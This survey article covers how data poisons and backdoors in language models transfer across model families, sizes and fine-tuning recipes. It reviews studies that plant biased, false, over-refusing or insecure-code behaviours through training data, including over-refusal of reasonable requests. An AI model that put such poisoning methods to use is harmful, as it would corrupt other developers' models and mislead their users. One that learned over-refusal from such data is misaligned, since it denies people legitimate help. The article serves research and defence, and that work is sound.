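# Transfer of language model poisons across model families and fine-tuning recipes

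## What it means for a language model poison to transfer

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. To poison a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, an attacker plants text where a developer is likely to collect it, aiming to make the finished model behave in a way they have chosen. The attacker seldom runs the training, and often doesn't know which developer will collect the text, which model it will be used to train, or what the developer will do to that model afterwards. A poison transfers if it works despite these unknowns. However, researchers use "transfer" for several different experiments, and success in one can be weak evidence about the others.

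### Training stages and where outsiders' text enters

The developer first pretrains a network, starting from random weights (its adjustable numbers), to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over billions or trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to reproduce example answers to prompts. Preference training then uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to score answers and adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

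Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* when they built agents that issue terminal commands. Whoever downloads the finished model may fine-tune it again, often with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A fine-tuning recipe is the data mixture, objective and settings of any such later training.

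Outsiders write some of the training text at every stage. Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, parts of which anyone can edit. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of poisoning the web. Other sources are public instruction sets, crowd workers and logged user conversations, according to *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026). Preference data relies heavily on crowdsourced annotation, and *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model's owner usually cannot trace how each pair came about. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a less obvious route for agents, in which an attacker poisons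 the environment where a developer records an agent's actions for later training, without touching the dataset itself.

### The basic terms, with an example

Suppose an attacker wants chatbots to answer questions about lighthouses in rhyme. They write 100 questions about lighthouses with rhyming answers and add them to a public instruction set, bringing it to 10,000 examples. Each of the 100 is a poison, a training example that an attacker has planted or altered to change the behaviour of the model trained on it, called the victim model. If the victim model rhymes about lighthouses and writes ordinary prose about everything else, it has a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger here is a topic, but it can also be a word, a phrase or a situation.

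*Gaperon* (2025) planted a similarly harmless backdoor in the pretraining data of its own suite of English-French models, so that other researchers would have a known one to study. Short Latin sequences switch the model's output from English to French or German.

Papers differ in how they use "poisoning" and "trigger". Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found "poisoning" used for two kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, as the lighthouse prankster does. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training and hands over a finished model. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, describe their attack as free of triggers because it acts on a whole kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, though the task still serves as a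 trigger.

The poison count in the example is 100 and the poisoning rate is 1%. If a developer adds 90,000 clean examples, the count stays at 100 but the rate falls to 0.1%. The rate also depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. Sun and colleagues put 10 poisoned examples among roughly 1,000 clean ones, which is about 1% of the examples, but in a typical configuration those 10 held 1.8% of the tokens. At pretraining scale, the same count can give very different rates. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of the tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest.

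The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Muhamed and colleagues write it in the usual form. Let $T$ be a set of test inputs held back from training, $\tau(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger put in, and $f$ the trained model. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(\tau(x)) \text{ shows the target behaviour}\right]$$

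where the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If the lighthouse model rhymes on 120 of 200 new lighthouse questions, its ASR is 60%. A careful study also asks about things that merely resemble the trigger (harbours, say) and about unrelated things, to find out how precisely the behaviour is confined.

### Three experiments under one name

Let $f(m, D)$ be the model a developer gets by training starting model $m$ on data $D$. Let $C$ be clean data and $P$ a set of poisons.

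In fixed-data transfer, the experimenter trains different models on the same $P$ and compares the ASR of $f(m_1, C \cup P)$ with that of $f(m_2, C \cup P)$. The same situation arises when two companies download the lighthouse file, and one fine-tunes a Llama model on it while the other fine-tunes a Qwen. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and other models on a dataset written by Google's Gemma 3.

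Of the three experiments, fixed-data transfer is closest to the situation of an attacker who does not know the victim, since that attacker cannot revise the text after writing it. A successful transfer is still evidence only about the models and recipes tested. Fixed-data transfer is also the most useful of the three experiments for a defender who has tested one model. Suppose a company fine-tunes its Llama on the lighthouse file, notices nothing odd, and wants to pass the file to a team that works with Qwen. If fixed poisons commonly work in one family and fail in another, the company cannot conclude from the Llama test that the file is safe for Qwen.

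Method transfer means running the same attack procedure afresh for each model and comparing $f(m_1, C \cup P_1)$ with $f(m_2, C \cup P_2)$. The poisons $P_1$ and $P_2$ may have no sentence in common. Muhamed and colleagues extended their procedure for choosing strong poison sets in this way, from Llama 3 to agents built on Qwen3-4B and to Kimi-K2.5, which they could fine-tune only through a commercial interface. Such a result shows a defender that the weakness is not limited to one model, but not whether a particular suspect file is dangerous to a second model. It is even less informative for an attacker who cannot rerun the procedure on the victim model.

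The distinction matters even when the procedure never uses a model, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are just two batches produced the same way. Across three backdoor settings on Llama 3 8B, with the model, clean data and poison count held fixed, Muhamed and colleagues measured ASRs from 3% to 80% depending only on which poison set they used. If two models are each tested with their own batch, a gap between them could therefore come from the batches rather than the models.

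Persistence concerns a single model over time. The experimenter poisons the model, trains it further on other data $C'$, and measures the ASR of $f(f(m, C \cup P), C')$. When Souly and colleagues kept training a backdoored model on clean text, for example, the ASR fell slowly. Persistence results matter to a defender who has downloaded somebody else's model and hopes that further fine-tuning will clean it, but they do not show whether the original poisons would have worked on a different model. An attacker who writes on the web needs both transfer and persistence, because the text has to work in an unknown base model and the behaviour has to last through whatever SFT and preference training the developer applies.

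The literature does not consistently distinguish these. Fendley and colleagues count a change of task under persistence, along with further fine-tuning and defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists persistence and transferability as separate attacker aims, and puts a change of task under transferability, along with changes of language and model family.

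### What the attacker knows, and what can differ

A transfer result means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) classifies them by the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life. The best-informed poisoner has the victim model's weights and can calculate how a given example would change them. An attacker who knows only the family (models from one developer that share a design, tokenizer and pretraining data) can test the poison on a smaller model in it. An attacker who knows the training recipe can rehearse the training, and one who knows the clean data can see what the poison has to compete with.

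An attacker can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service may know every training example but have no access to the weights. The "oracle-only" attacker in Muhamed and colleagues' work never looks inside the model, but can learn a great deal about it by training it on a trial poison set and measuring the ASR, and repeating this several hundred times.

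The least informed attacker knows nothing about the victim, and a poison made under that condition is called victim-agnostic. Hu and colleagues assume nearly this little knowledge. Their attacker can add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of it, but does not know the architecture, tokenizer, clean data, training settings or chat format. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning papers instead assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. An ASR obtained under that assumption applies to a better-informed attacker than one who simply posts poisoned text on a forum.

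An attacker who doesn't know the victim model can design or select poisons on a surrogate model. Transfer then depends on how the two models differ. Tokenizers split text differently, so an unusual trigger string that is one token in the surrogate may be six in the victim. A trigger topic, such as lighthouses, is probably less sensitive to this. Pretraining data determines what the model already associates with the trigger and how easily it produces the target behaviour. For example, a model pretrained on little verse may rhyme badly with or without the poison. Size affects how much a model learns from a few examples. Chat formats, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, vary between developers, and a poison that imitates one format may be unfamiliar text to a model trained on another.

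The training objective can also differ. A lighthouse question with a rhyming answer is a complete SFT example, but preference training also needs a second, worse answer, which someone has to supply. An experiment that moves a poison from SFT to DPO has therefore usually changed the poison as well as the recipe.

### Why success rates from different studies do not line up

An ASR of 80% in one paper and 40% in another look like measurements on one scale. They rarely are.

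| Study | Planted behaviour | What the study counts or measures |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining from scratch | Gibberish | Rise in perplexity, with a rise above 50 taken as success |
| Souly and colleagues, resumed pretraining | Switching from English to German | Share of triggered outputs that change language |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Complying with requests the model should refuse | Verdict of another language model acting as judge |
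| Sun and colleagues | Mentioning a planted name, place, animal or year | Keyword match |
| Draganov and colleagues | Favouring a person, country or religion | Naming it as a favourite or, on a looser count, naming it or something close to it |
| Fu and colleagues | Mentioning a brand or political subject | Frequency with the trigger, minus the frequency in a clean model |
| Hu and colleagues | Issuing a fixed command | At least one hit in 32 attempts |

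Perplexity, in the first row, measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is high for gibberish and is not a percentage. Draganov and colleagues' two counts give different figures for the same models, and the looser count was consistently higher for two of their four main targets.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out when a comparison of ASRs is legitimate. They wrote about jailbreaks, prompts that get a finished model to break its rules, but the arithmetic is indifferent to how the behaviour got into the model. Their first condition is that the two figures estimate the same kind of quantity. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is

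$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p = 5\%$, the chance of at least one success in $K = 32$ attempts is 81%. Counting this way raises the score without any change to the model. Hu and colleagues' largest agent scores 92.7% when one success in 32 attempts is enough, but 50.9% per single attempt.

Readers cannot convert between the success rate on single attempts and the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts unless they know how success varies across prompts. Two models can both succeed on 10% of single attempts and still differ widely over 32. If every prompt has a 10% chance of success on the first model, its rate over 32 attempts is about 97%. If a tenth of the prompts always succeed on the second model and the rest never do, its rate stays at 10%.

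Chouldechova and colleagues' second condition is that the measurement be valid, and this one bears directly on comparisons between families. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The ASR that the study will report, on average, is

$$\mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

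In their worked example, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The reported ASRs are 46% and 60%, because the judge undercounts successes for one system and overcounts them for the other. In a transfer study, this 14-point gap would look like a difference in vulnerability. Keyword matching is more uniform, but it counts a sentence as a success even when the sentence mentions the planted name only to dismiss it.

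### What a clean-trained control is for

Models sometimes show the planted behavior without having been poisoned. For example, some of the 200 lighthouse questions may ask for a verse, which any capable chatbot will answer in rhyme. To measure how much of an ASR comes from the poison, the experimenter trains a second copy of the same starting model with the same recipe, on data without the poisons, and gives it the same triggered test.

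How well a poison transfers depends on how much it raises each model's score above that of the same model trained on clean data. Suppose a poisoned Llama rhymes on 60% of the questions and a poisoned Qwen on 45%, while the clean-trained Llama rhymes on 5% and the clean-trained Qwen on 40%. The poison added 55 points to Llama but only 5 to Qwen, so it has hardly transferred. Fu and colleagues build this subtraction into their definition of success. Draganov and colleagues report the control separately. The model that wrote their poisoned data also wrote a clean set from the same user prompts, without the instruction to favour the target, and models trained on the clean set scored near zero.

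The untouched starting model is a poor substitute for a clean-trained control, since fine-tuning on innocent data can itself change how often a model rhymes, refuses or names a brand. Testing the poisoned model without the trigger serves a different purpose, which is to check whether the behaviour appears only when the trigger is present. Hu and colleagues ran both checks. Their clean models never issued the planted command, even with the trigger present, and their poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples without a trigger. Because the background rate of a behaviour can differ between models, a comparison across twelve victim models needs twelve clean-trained controls, and a study of whether a poison persists through later training must put its control through that training too.

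## Poisoned text written without reference to any model

In several of the best-known poisoning studies, the attackers had no access to the victim model's weights, gradients or answers. They wrote the poisoned text in ordinary prose, about names, brands, political topics and medicine.

Such text can work on a model its author has never seen because training treats all text in the same way. A developer adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss, and for a question $x$ with answer $y$ the loss is

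$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer. The formula is the same for Llama, for Qwen and for a model that nobody has built yet. The only way to reduce the loss on a lighthouse question is to make the rhyming answer more probable.

But the prankster also wants rhymes in reply to questions that are not in the file. Let $g(x, y)$ be the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more probable. One small training step of size $\eta$ on the poison changes the log-probability of some other answer $y'$ to some other question $x'$ by about

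$$\eta \; g(x', y') \cdot g(x, y)$$

For the poison itself, this product is the squared length of the gradient, which cannot be negative in any model. For a new question, it depends on how similarly the model processes that question and the one in the poison, which is a result of its earlier training. Models trained on much of the same web text will probably each process one question about lighthouses much like another, though the product may still be several times larger in one model than in another.

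An attack that requires no knowledge of the victim model can still work far better on some models than on others. A description of how the attacker made the poison is enough to show that the attack requires no such knowledge, but showing that it works equally well across models requires training several of them on the poison. Most of the studies below trained models from a single family.

### Ordinary names as triggers

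In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to turn an ordinary name into a trigger that would work even on tasks that contained no poisoned examples. They attacked the Tk-Instruct models, which are versions of Google's T5 fine-tuned on a large public collection of tasks with written instructions, at sizes between 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

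The main experiment used ten training datasets of roughly 500 examples each, half about the sentiment of a text and half about whether it was toxic. Five of the ten contained poisons that mentioned a film character. The test inserted the character's name into negative texts from 13 other tasks and measured how often the model labelled them as positive. With enough poisons, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters mislabelled these texts nearly 100% of the time. In the 3-billion-parameter model, 100 poisons, about 2% of the training data, produced a rate of 92.8%.

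Those figures come from mislabelled poisons, in which a negative text about the character carries a positive label. A person checking the data by hand could notice the wrong label. When Wan and colleagues used only correctly labelled poisons, 100 produced a rate of 55.6% and 400 produced 77.6%.

Wan and colleagues assumed an attacker who has no access to the victim but does use a model. They started from a much simpler classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, and worked out which examples would move the name's weight furthest. These are texts that repeat the name and that the classifier gets badly wrong. They scored candidate texts on both properties, using a surrogate model to measure the second. The scoring seems to have had mixed value compared with choosing mislabelled texts at random. The random texts did better on new sentiment tasks, at 83.8% against 69.2%, but much worse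 on new toxicity tasks, at 37.7% against 70.7%. So the random texts, which are the victim-agnostic version of the attack, worked well on tasks close to their source but transferred less well to more distant ones.

Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack. The 3-billion-parameter model's misclassification rate was more than double the 770-million model's, and the 11-billion model's was close to the maximum. But the 11-billion model was less affected than the 770-million one by a second attack, in which Wan and colleagues tried to make the name ruin the model's output on any task, including translation and summarising. On 119 tasks that the models had not trained on, the name lowered the 770-million model's score by 36.9 points on average and the 11-billion model's by 25.0. An unpoisoned model lost about 8 points, because inserting a name can make the reference answer wrong.

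Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, object that these size patterns are based on three model sizes from one series and have no error bars. Some configurations of the second attack were very noisy. When Wan and colleagues spread the poisons over 18 training tasks, repeated runs lost between 8.0 and 43.5 points, but with 36 tasks the range narrowed to 42.9 to 46.0 points.

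### Topics, brands and refusals

A trigger can be a whole topic rather than a name, as in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023). In virtual prompt injection, the poisoned model responds to any question on the topic as if the user had added an instruction, such as to be negative. The main model poisoned was Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of its 52,000 fine-tuning examples, or 1%, with questions on the chosen topic and slanted answers.

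On 200 new questions about each topic, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for Joe Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues also trained a model on the same added questions with neutral answers, and its shares of negative answers were 0.5%, 4% and 8.5%. This control rules out the possibility that extra text about a topic, whatever its slant, makes a model more negative about it. Even 26 poisons, or 0.05% of the data, raised the share for Biden to 26%.

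They also tried to make the model add a harmless line of code whenever it wrote in Python. The line appeared in 39.6% of Python answers and 3.0% of Java answers, but the attack had no effect at poisoning rates below 0.5%. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the sentiment results were about the same and the code attack was weaker. Wan and colleagues also found that the effect of model size depended on the behaviour the attacker wanted.

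In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) studied two further behaviours: content injection, where the model mentions a brand name in its answers, and over-refusal, where it declines reasonable requests with a plausible excuse. Their method, AutoPoison, keeps existing questions from an instruction set and replaces the answers with ones written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They poisoned 1% to 10% of a 52,000-example set and trained three sizes of Meta's OPT, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They tested the models on human-written questions from a separate dataset.

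Brand mentions increased with the poisoning rate and were more common in larger models. The middle-sized model, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned over-refusal fastest. Shu and colleagues counted only refusals that gave a reason, as judged by another model. They compared AutoPoison with a cruder attack that always used the same stock refusal. As the share of stock refusals in the training data grew, the victim model gave fewer refusals with reasons. An attacker who doesn't know the victim model still has to write answers that teach the intended behaviour rather than a fixed phrase.

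The choice of questions matters too. Yan and colleagues adapted AutoPoison to attach negative slants to questions on any subject. At the same 1% rate, the model answered negatively about Biden 10.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% when all the poisons were about him.

The attackers in both studies knew nothing about the victim's weights, but they had useful information about its fine-tuning recipe. Shu and colleagues took their questions from the victim's own instruction set. Yan and colleagues generated new questions the way Alpaca's developers had, and produced their poisoned answers with the same OpenAI model that had written Alpaca's clean ones. Such a close match to the surrounding data favours the attacker, and someone posting poisoned text on a forum could not rely on achieving it.

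This type of poison is still in use. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, includes one. The trigger is a famous person, with no marker added to the prompt, and the planted behaviour is hostility towards that person.

### False claims in pretraining data

Misinformation is simpler still, since the attacker only has to state something false. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) tested this kind of attack using The Pile, a public text collection that developers often use for pretraining. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write false articles about them. According to TechSpot, they trained models on copies of The Pile in which misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. These models produced more misinformation on the targeted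 topics and more harmful text on other medical subjects.

The researchers then reduced the share of poisoned text, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, according to a passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. They report that this took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same poisoning rate, but that figure is a share of all answers, not an increase. Harm was judged in a blinded clinical review, according to Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), which makes the measure more direct than a keyword count. Standard medical benchmarks did not separate the poisoned models from the controls.

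The researchers also extrapolated that a similar attack on Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles, but they did not poison that model. The estimate is 20 times the 2,000 articles because LLaMA 2's two trillion training tokens are 20 times 100 billion. It is right only if the required poisoning rate stays constant as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues' results with 250 documents give reason to doubt this, at least for backdoors.

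In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used no language model to write the poisoned text. For each of three pairs of rival companies, they wrote 60 short questions and answers by hand, all favouring the same company in the pair. They mixed 40 of these into pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. The test compares the probability of a sentence praising the favoured company with that of the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models gave the sentence praising the favoured company the higher probability 52% to 55% of the time.

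When the poisons made up 0.1% of the tokens, that figure rose by 18.6 to 20.7 points in all five model sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At 0.001%, it rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more training text, so at the same rate the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The larger rise may therefore not mean that larger models are more vulnerable.

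An attacker who doesn't know the victim model also doesn't know its chat format, so Graf and colleagues tried three layouts: a transcript with named speakers, a question and answer with short labels, and plain text. At the 0.1% rate, all three raised the preference by 17 to 21 points before any fine-tuning. However, they tested each model in the layout of its own poisons, so the result doesn't show that a preference learned in one layout would appear in another. Clean SFT afterwards weakened the effect considerably, especially in the larger models.

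In Graf and colleagues' experiment, little text contradicted the false or slanted text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models further on text that mixed true and false versions of the same 52 facts in varying proportions. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false version in 5% to 9% of cases. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were false, for every model size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The proportion of false statements made far more difference than the size of the model.

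What a model already knows about a subject should also affect how well a poison works, which is one reason to expect families to differ. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was their hardest topic to poison because the pretraining data already contained so much discussion of it, and that OpenAI was the easiest because it was relatively new. Similarly, Shu and colleagues found that an invented brand entered the answers more readily than real ones. However, Churina and colleagues found larger shifts on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones. Opinions, brand names and facts may behave differently. For now, neither an attacker nor a defender could use a subject's popularity to predict how well a poison about it would work.

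The clearest case of text written without reference to any model comes from Tian and Rizoiu, who poisoned a Qwen3.5 model with Facebook posts from January 2020 about the Australian bushfires. The posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The people who wrote the posts were addressing other people, years before the model existed.

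Tian and Rizoiu trained the model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, it said that people had been arrested for arson. It made this claim in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected versions of the posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183. In a follow-up, the model still made the false claim in 58.3% of answers after training on passages that gave the correct number but kept the false wording about arrests.

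### Tests on more than one family

Wan and colleagues, Graf and colleagues, and Churina and colleagues each trained models from a single family. Alber and colleagues used altered copies of a single corpus, and their LLaMA 2 figure is only an estimate. Yan and colleagues report one test outside the Llama family, in a footnote. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and it answered negatively about Biden 29% of the time, against 0.5% for a clean model. The attack clearly worked on a second family. The figure for Alpaca was 44.5%, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses a different recipe, so it is harder to tell whether the attack worked less well on GPT-3.5.

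Shu and colleagues tested content injection on two families, OPT and Llama, both from Meta. At poisoning rates up to 5%, the first Llama model mentioned the injected brand about as often as an OPT model of similar size, and Llama 2 mentioned it less often. They drew all their poisons from one pool of 5,200 questions, so the comparison comes close to holding the data fixed. They ran the over-refusal attack only on OPT.

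Bowen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3 to write one set of questions about Biden with hostile answers in the style of a television commentator. They mixed 25 to 100 of these into 5,000 examples and trained 24 open models on the result. The models came from eight series of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Yi and had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, also learned a marked bias from this data, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score.

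Larger open models generally learned more of the bias. The trend was statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.022) but not after the first three. Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues suspect that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable rather than the largest unusually robust. Their regression gives each series its own baseline, so it measures the effect of size within a series, not differences between families. Their main score is the change in behaviour from the model before fine-tuning, rather than the difference from a control trained on clean data.

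Tian and Rizoiu did use clean-trained controls, for eight models from four families. They trained each model on statements giving the wrong capital for certain countries, 1,000 per country, and trained a copy on the same text with the right capitals. They measured the damage directly by checking whether the model assigned a higher probability to the right or the wrong capital. They also measured it indirectly with a game in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule uses its answers to pick one of eight cities as the capital. The game does not appear in the training data.

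| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | Rise in false capital picked in the game | Fall in correct picks in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 14.4 points | 22.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 4.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 3.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 4.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.7 points | 7.4 points |
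| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 10.3 points | 26.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 3.8 points | 5.3 points |

The false statements worked almost equally well on every victim model by the direct measure, but in the game, false picks rose six times as much for Gemma-2-9B as for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. Gemma's correct picks also fell by much more than its false picks rose, so many of its new errors were cities that the poisons had not promoted. The direct scores are so close to 100% that they could hide differences in how strongly each model learned the claim, and a smaller dose of poison might have revealed them.

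## One attack compared across model families and sizes

Several benchmark studies poison many models with smaller doses than Tian and Rizoiu used. Each study trains and tests its models in much the same way, so differences in scoring are less likely to explain the results than in comparisons between separate papers.

### Ten poisons in twelve models

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi), with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each training set held 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples of a task outside those 20. The main target task was writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems mentioned something the attacker had chosen, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 500 new poems that also mentioned it.

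The poisons varied in four ways. The planted item was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. It was either one fixed item or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. It appeared once or five times in each poisoned poem, and the poems were about 100, 500 or 1,000 words long. The table gives each model's average and highest results across the 16 versions of the attack that used poems of about 500 words.

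| Model | Mean ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.6% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen-2-3B | 30.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2-32B | 47.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 33.7% | 84.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.7% | 77.5% |

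The mean over all 12 models was 38.8%, and every model except Mistral-7B exceeded 70% on at least one version of the attack. The planted items appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on unrelated tasks. All the models seem to have trained on the same poisons, since the poison set used to plant years had the same number of distinct years for every victim model. If so, this is fixed-data transfer, and it worked to some degree in every family.

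Gemma-2-9B was one of the models attacked, and it also helped select the poisoned data. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the poisoned poems, and Gemma-2-9B rated how naturally each one included the planted item, so that the most natural version could go into the training set. This gave the attack no obvious advantage against Gemma-2-9B, whose mean ASR was slightly below average.

Small differences between models in the table may be noise. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on three of the models with three random selections of data. Qwen-2-7B is just ahead of Gemma-2-9B in the table, but its average over the three selections is slightly lower, at 34.8% against 35.7%. For some individual versions of the attack, one model's results had a standard deviation of 16 points across the selections.

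The background rate is also somewhat uncertain. Before fine-tuning, the models never mentioned the planted items on unrelated tasks. But poems often contain animals, so some successes on the poem task would probably have occurred without poisoning.

### What predicted success

The design of the poison affected the attack success rate more than the choice of model did. With a fixed item, five mentions per poem gave a mean success rate of 57.7% across the 12 models, and one mention gave 26.0%. When the attacker planted a whole category with five mentions, the mean was 77.9% for years but only 12.7% for people's names.

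The gap between years and names seems to arise because the models generalised more from the years than from the names. The ten poisons contained seven different years, but the trained models used 39 different years on average, so they had learned to put a year in the poem rather than repeat the ones they had seen. With names, they mostly reused the two or three from the poisons.

Longer poems were harder to poison. For a fixed item with one mention, the mean ASR fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000. The mean also varied by task. It was 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for stories expanded from a summary of an event, and 12.3% for stories built around a list of facts, which leave less room for an unrelated item.

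Sun and colleagues then compared these factors with model size across 864 combinations of task, model and poison design. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two orderings agree. After they controlled for the other factors, the correlation with ASR was +0.46 for the task, −0.40 for length, +0.37 for the number of mentions and a statistically insignificant +0.05 for model size (p = 0.13).

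They also trained a simple classifier to predict whether the ASR would be low (under 20%), medium or high (over 50%). When trained on the poem results for 11 models, it was right about the twelfth 71.2% of the time. When trained on only the poem task, it was right 47.9% of the time on one of the story tasks and 37.8% on the other. So it predicted results fairly well for a new model but much less well for a new task. Adding the length of the task's input improved its predictions for new tasks considerably, but that improvement is weak evidence because there were only three tasks to learn from.

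The correlation of +0.05 does not show that size has no effect. Sun and colleagues sorted the models into three size groups, and both models in the largest group are from the Qwen-2 series. The 864 combinations also come from only 12 models, so they provide much less independent evidence about size than about the number of mentions, which the researchers could vary within each model.

### A size effect across 24 models

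Bowen and colleagues found an effect of model size across 24 open models from eight series. They tested three situations. In the first, represented by data about Joe Biden, a well-meaning developer's news articles happen to lean one way. In the second, a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service hides harmful questions and answers among passages from books to make the model comply with harmful requests. In the third, an outsider plants code examples that teach the model to write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year.

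They fitted the rise in each model's score during fine-tuning, $\Delta$, to

$$\Delta = \alpha_s + \gamma_r + \beta \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ is a baseline for model series $s$ and $\gamma_r$ is a baseline for poisoning rate $r$. A positive $\beta$ means that within a series, at the same poisoning rate, larger models learned more of the planted behaviour.

After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful requests (p = 0.001), 0.040 for bias against Biden (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for insecure code (p = 0.129). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scores about 0.145 higher on harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was significant after every pass for harmful requests, but was never significant for insecure code.

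Gemma 2 reversed the trend on harmful requests as well as bias, with larger models appearing less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight series is probably extreme partly by chance, so they applied a correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. After five passes through the training data, the corrected probability that larger Gemma 2 models are less vulnerable was 96% for harmful requests, over 99.9% for bias and 64% for insecure code. They suggest that the cause may be distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

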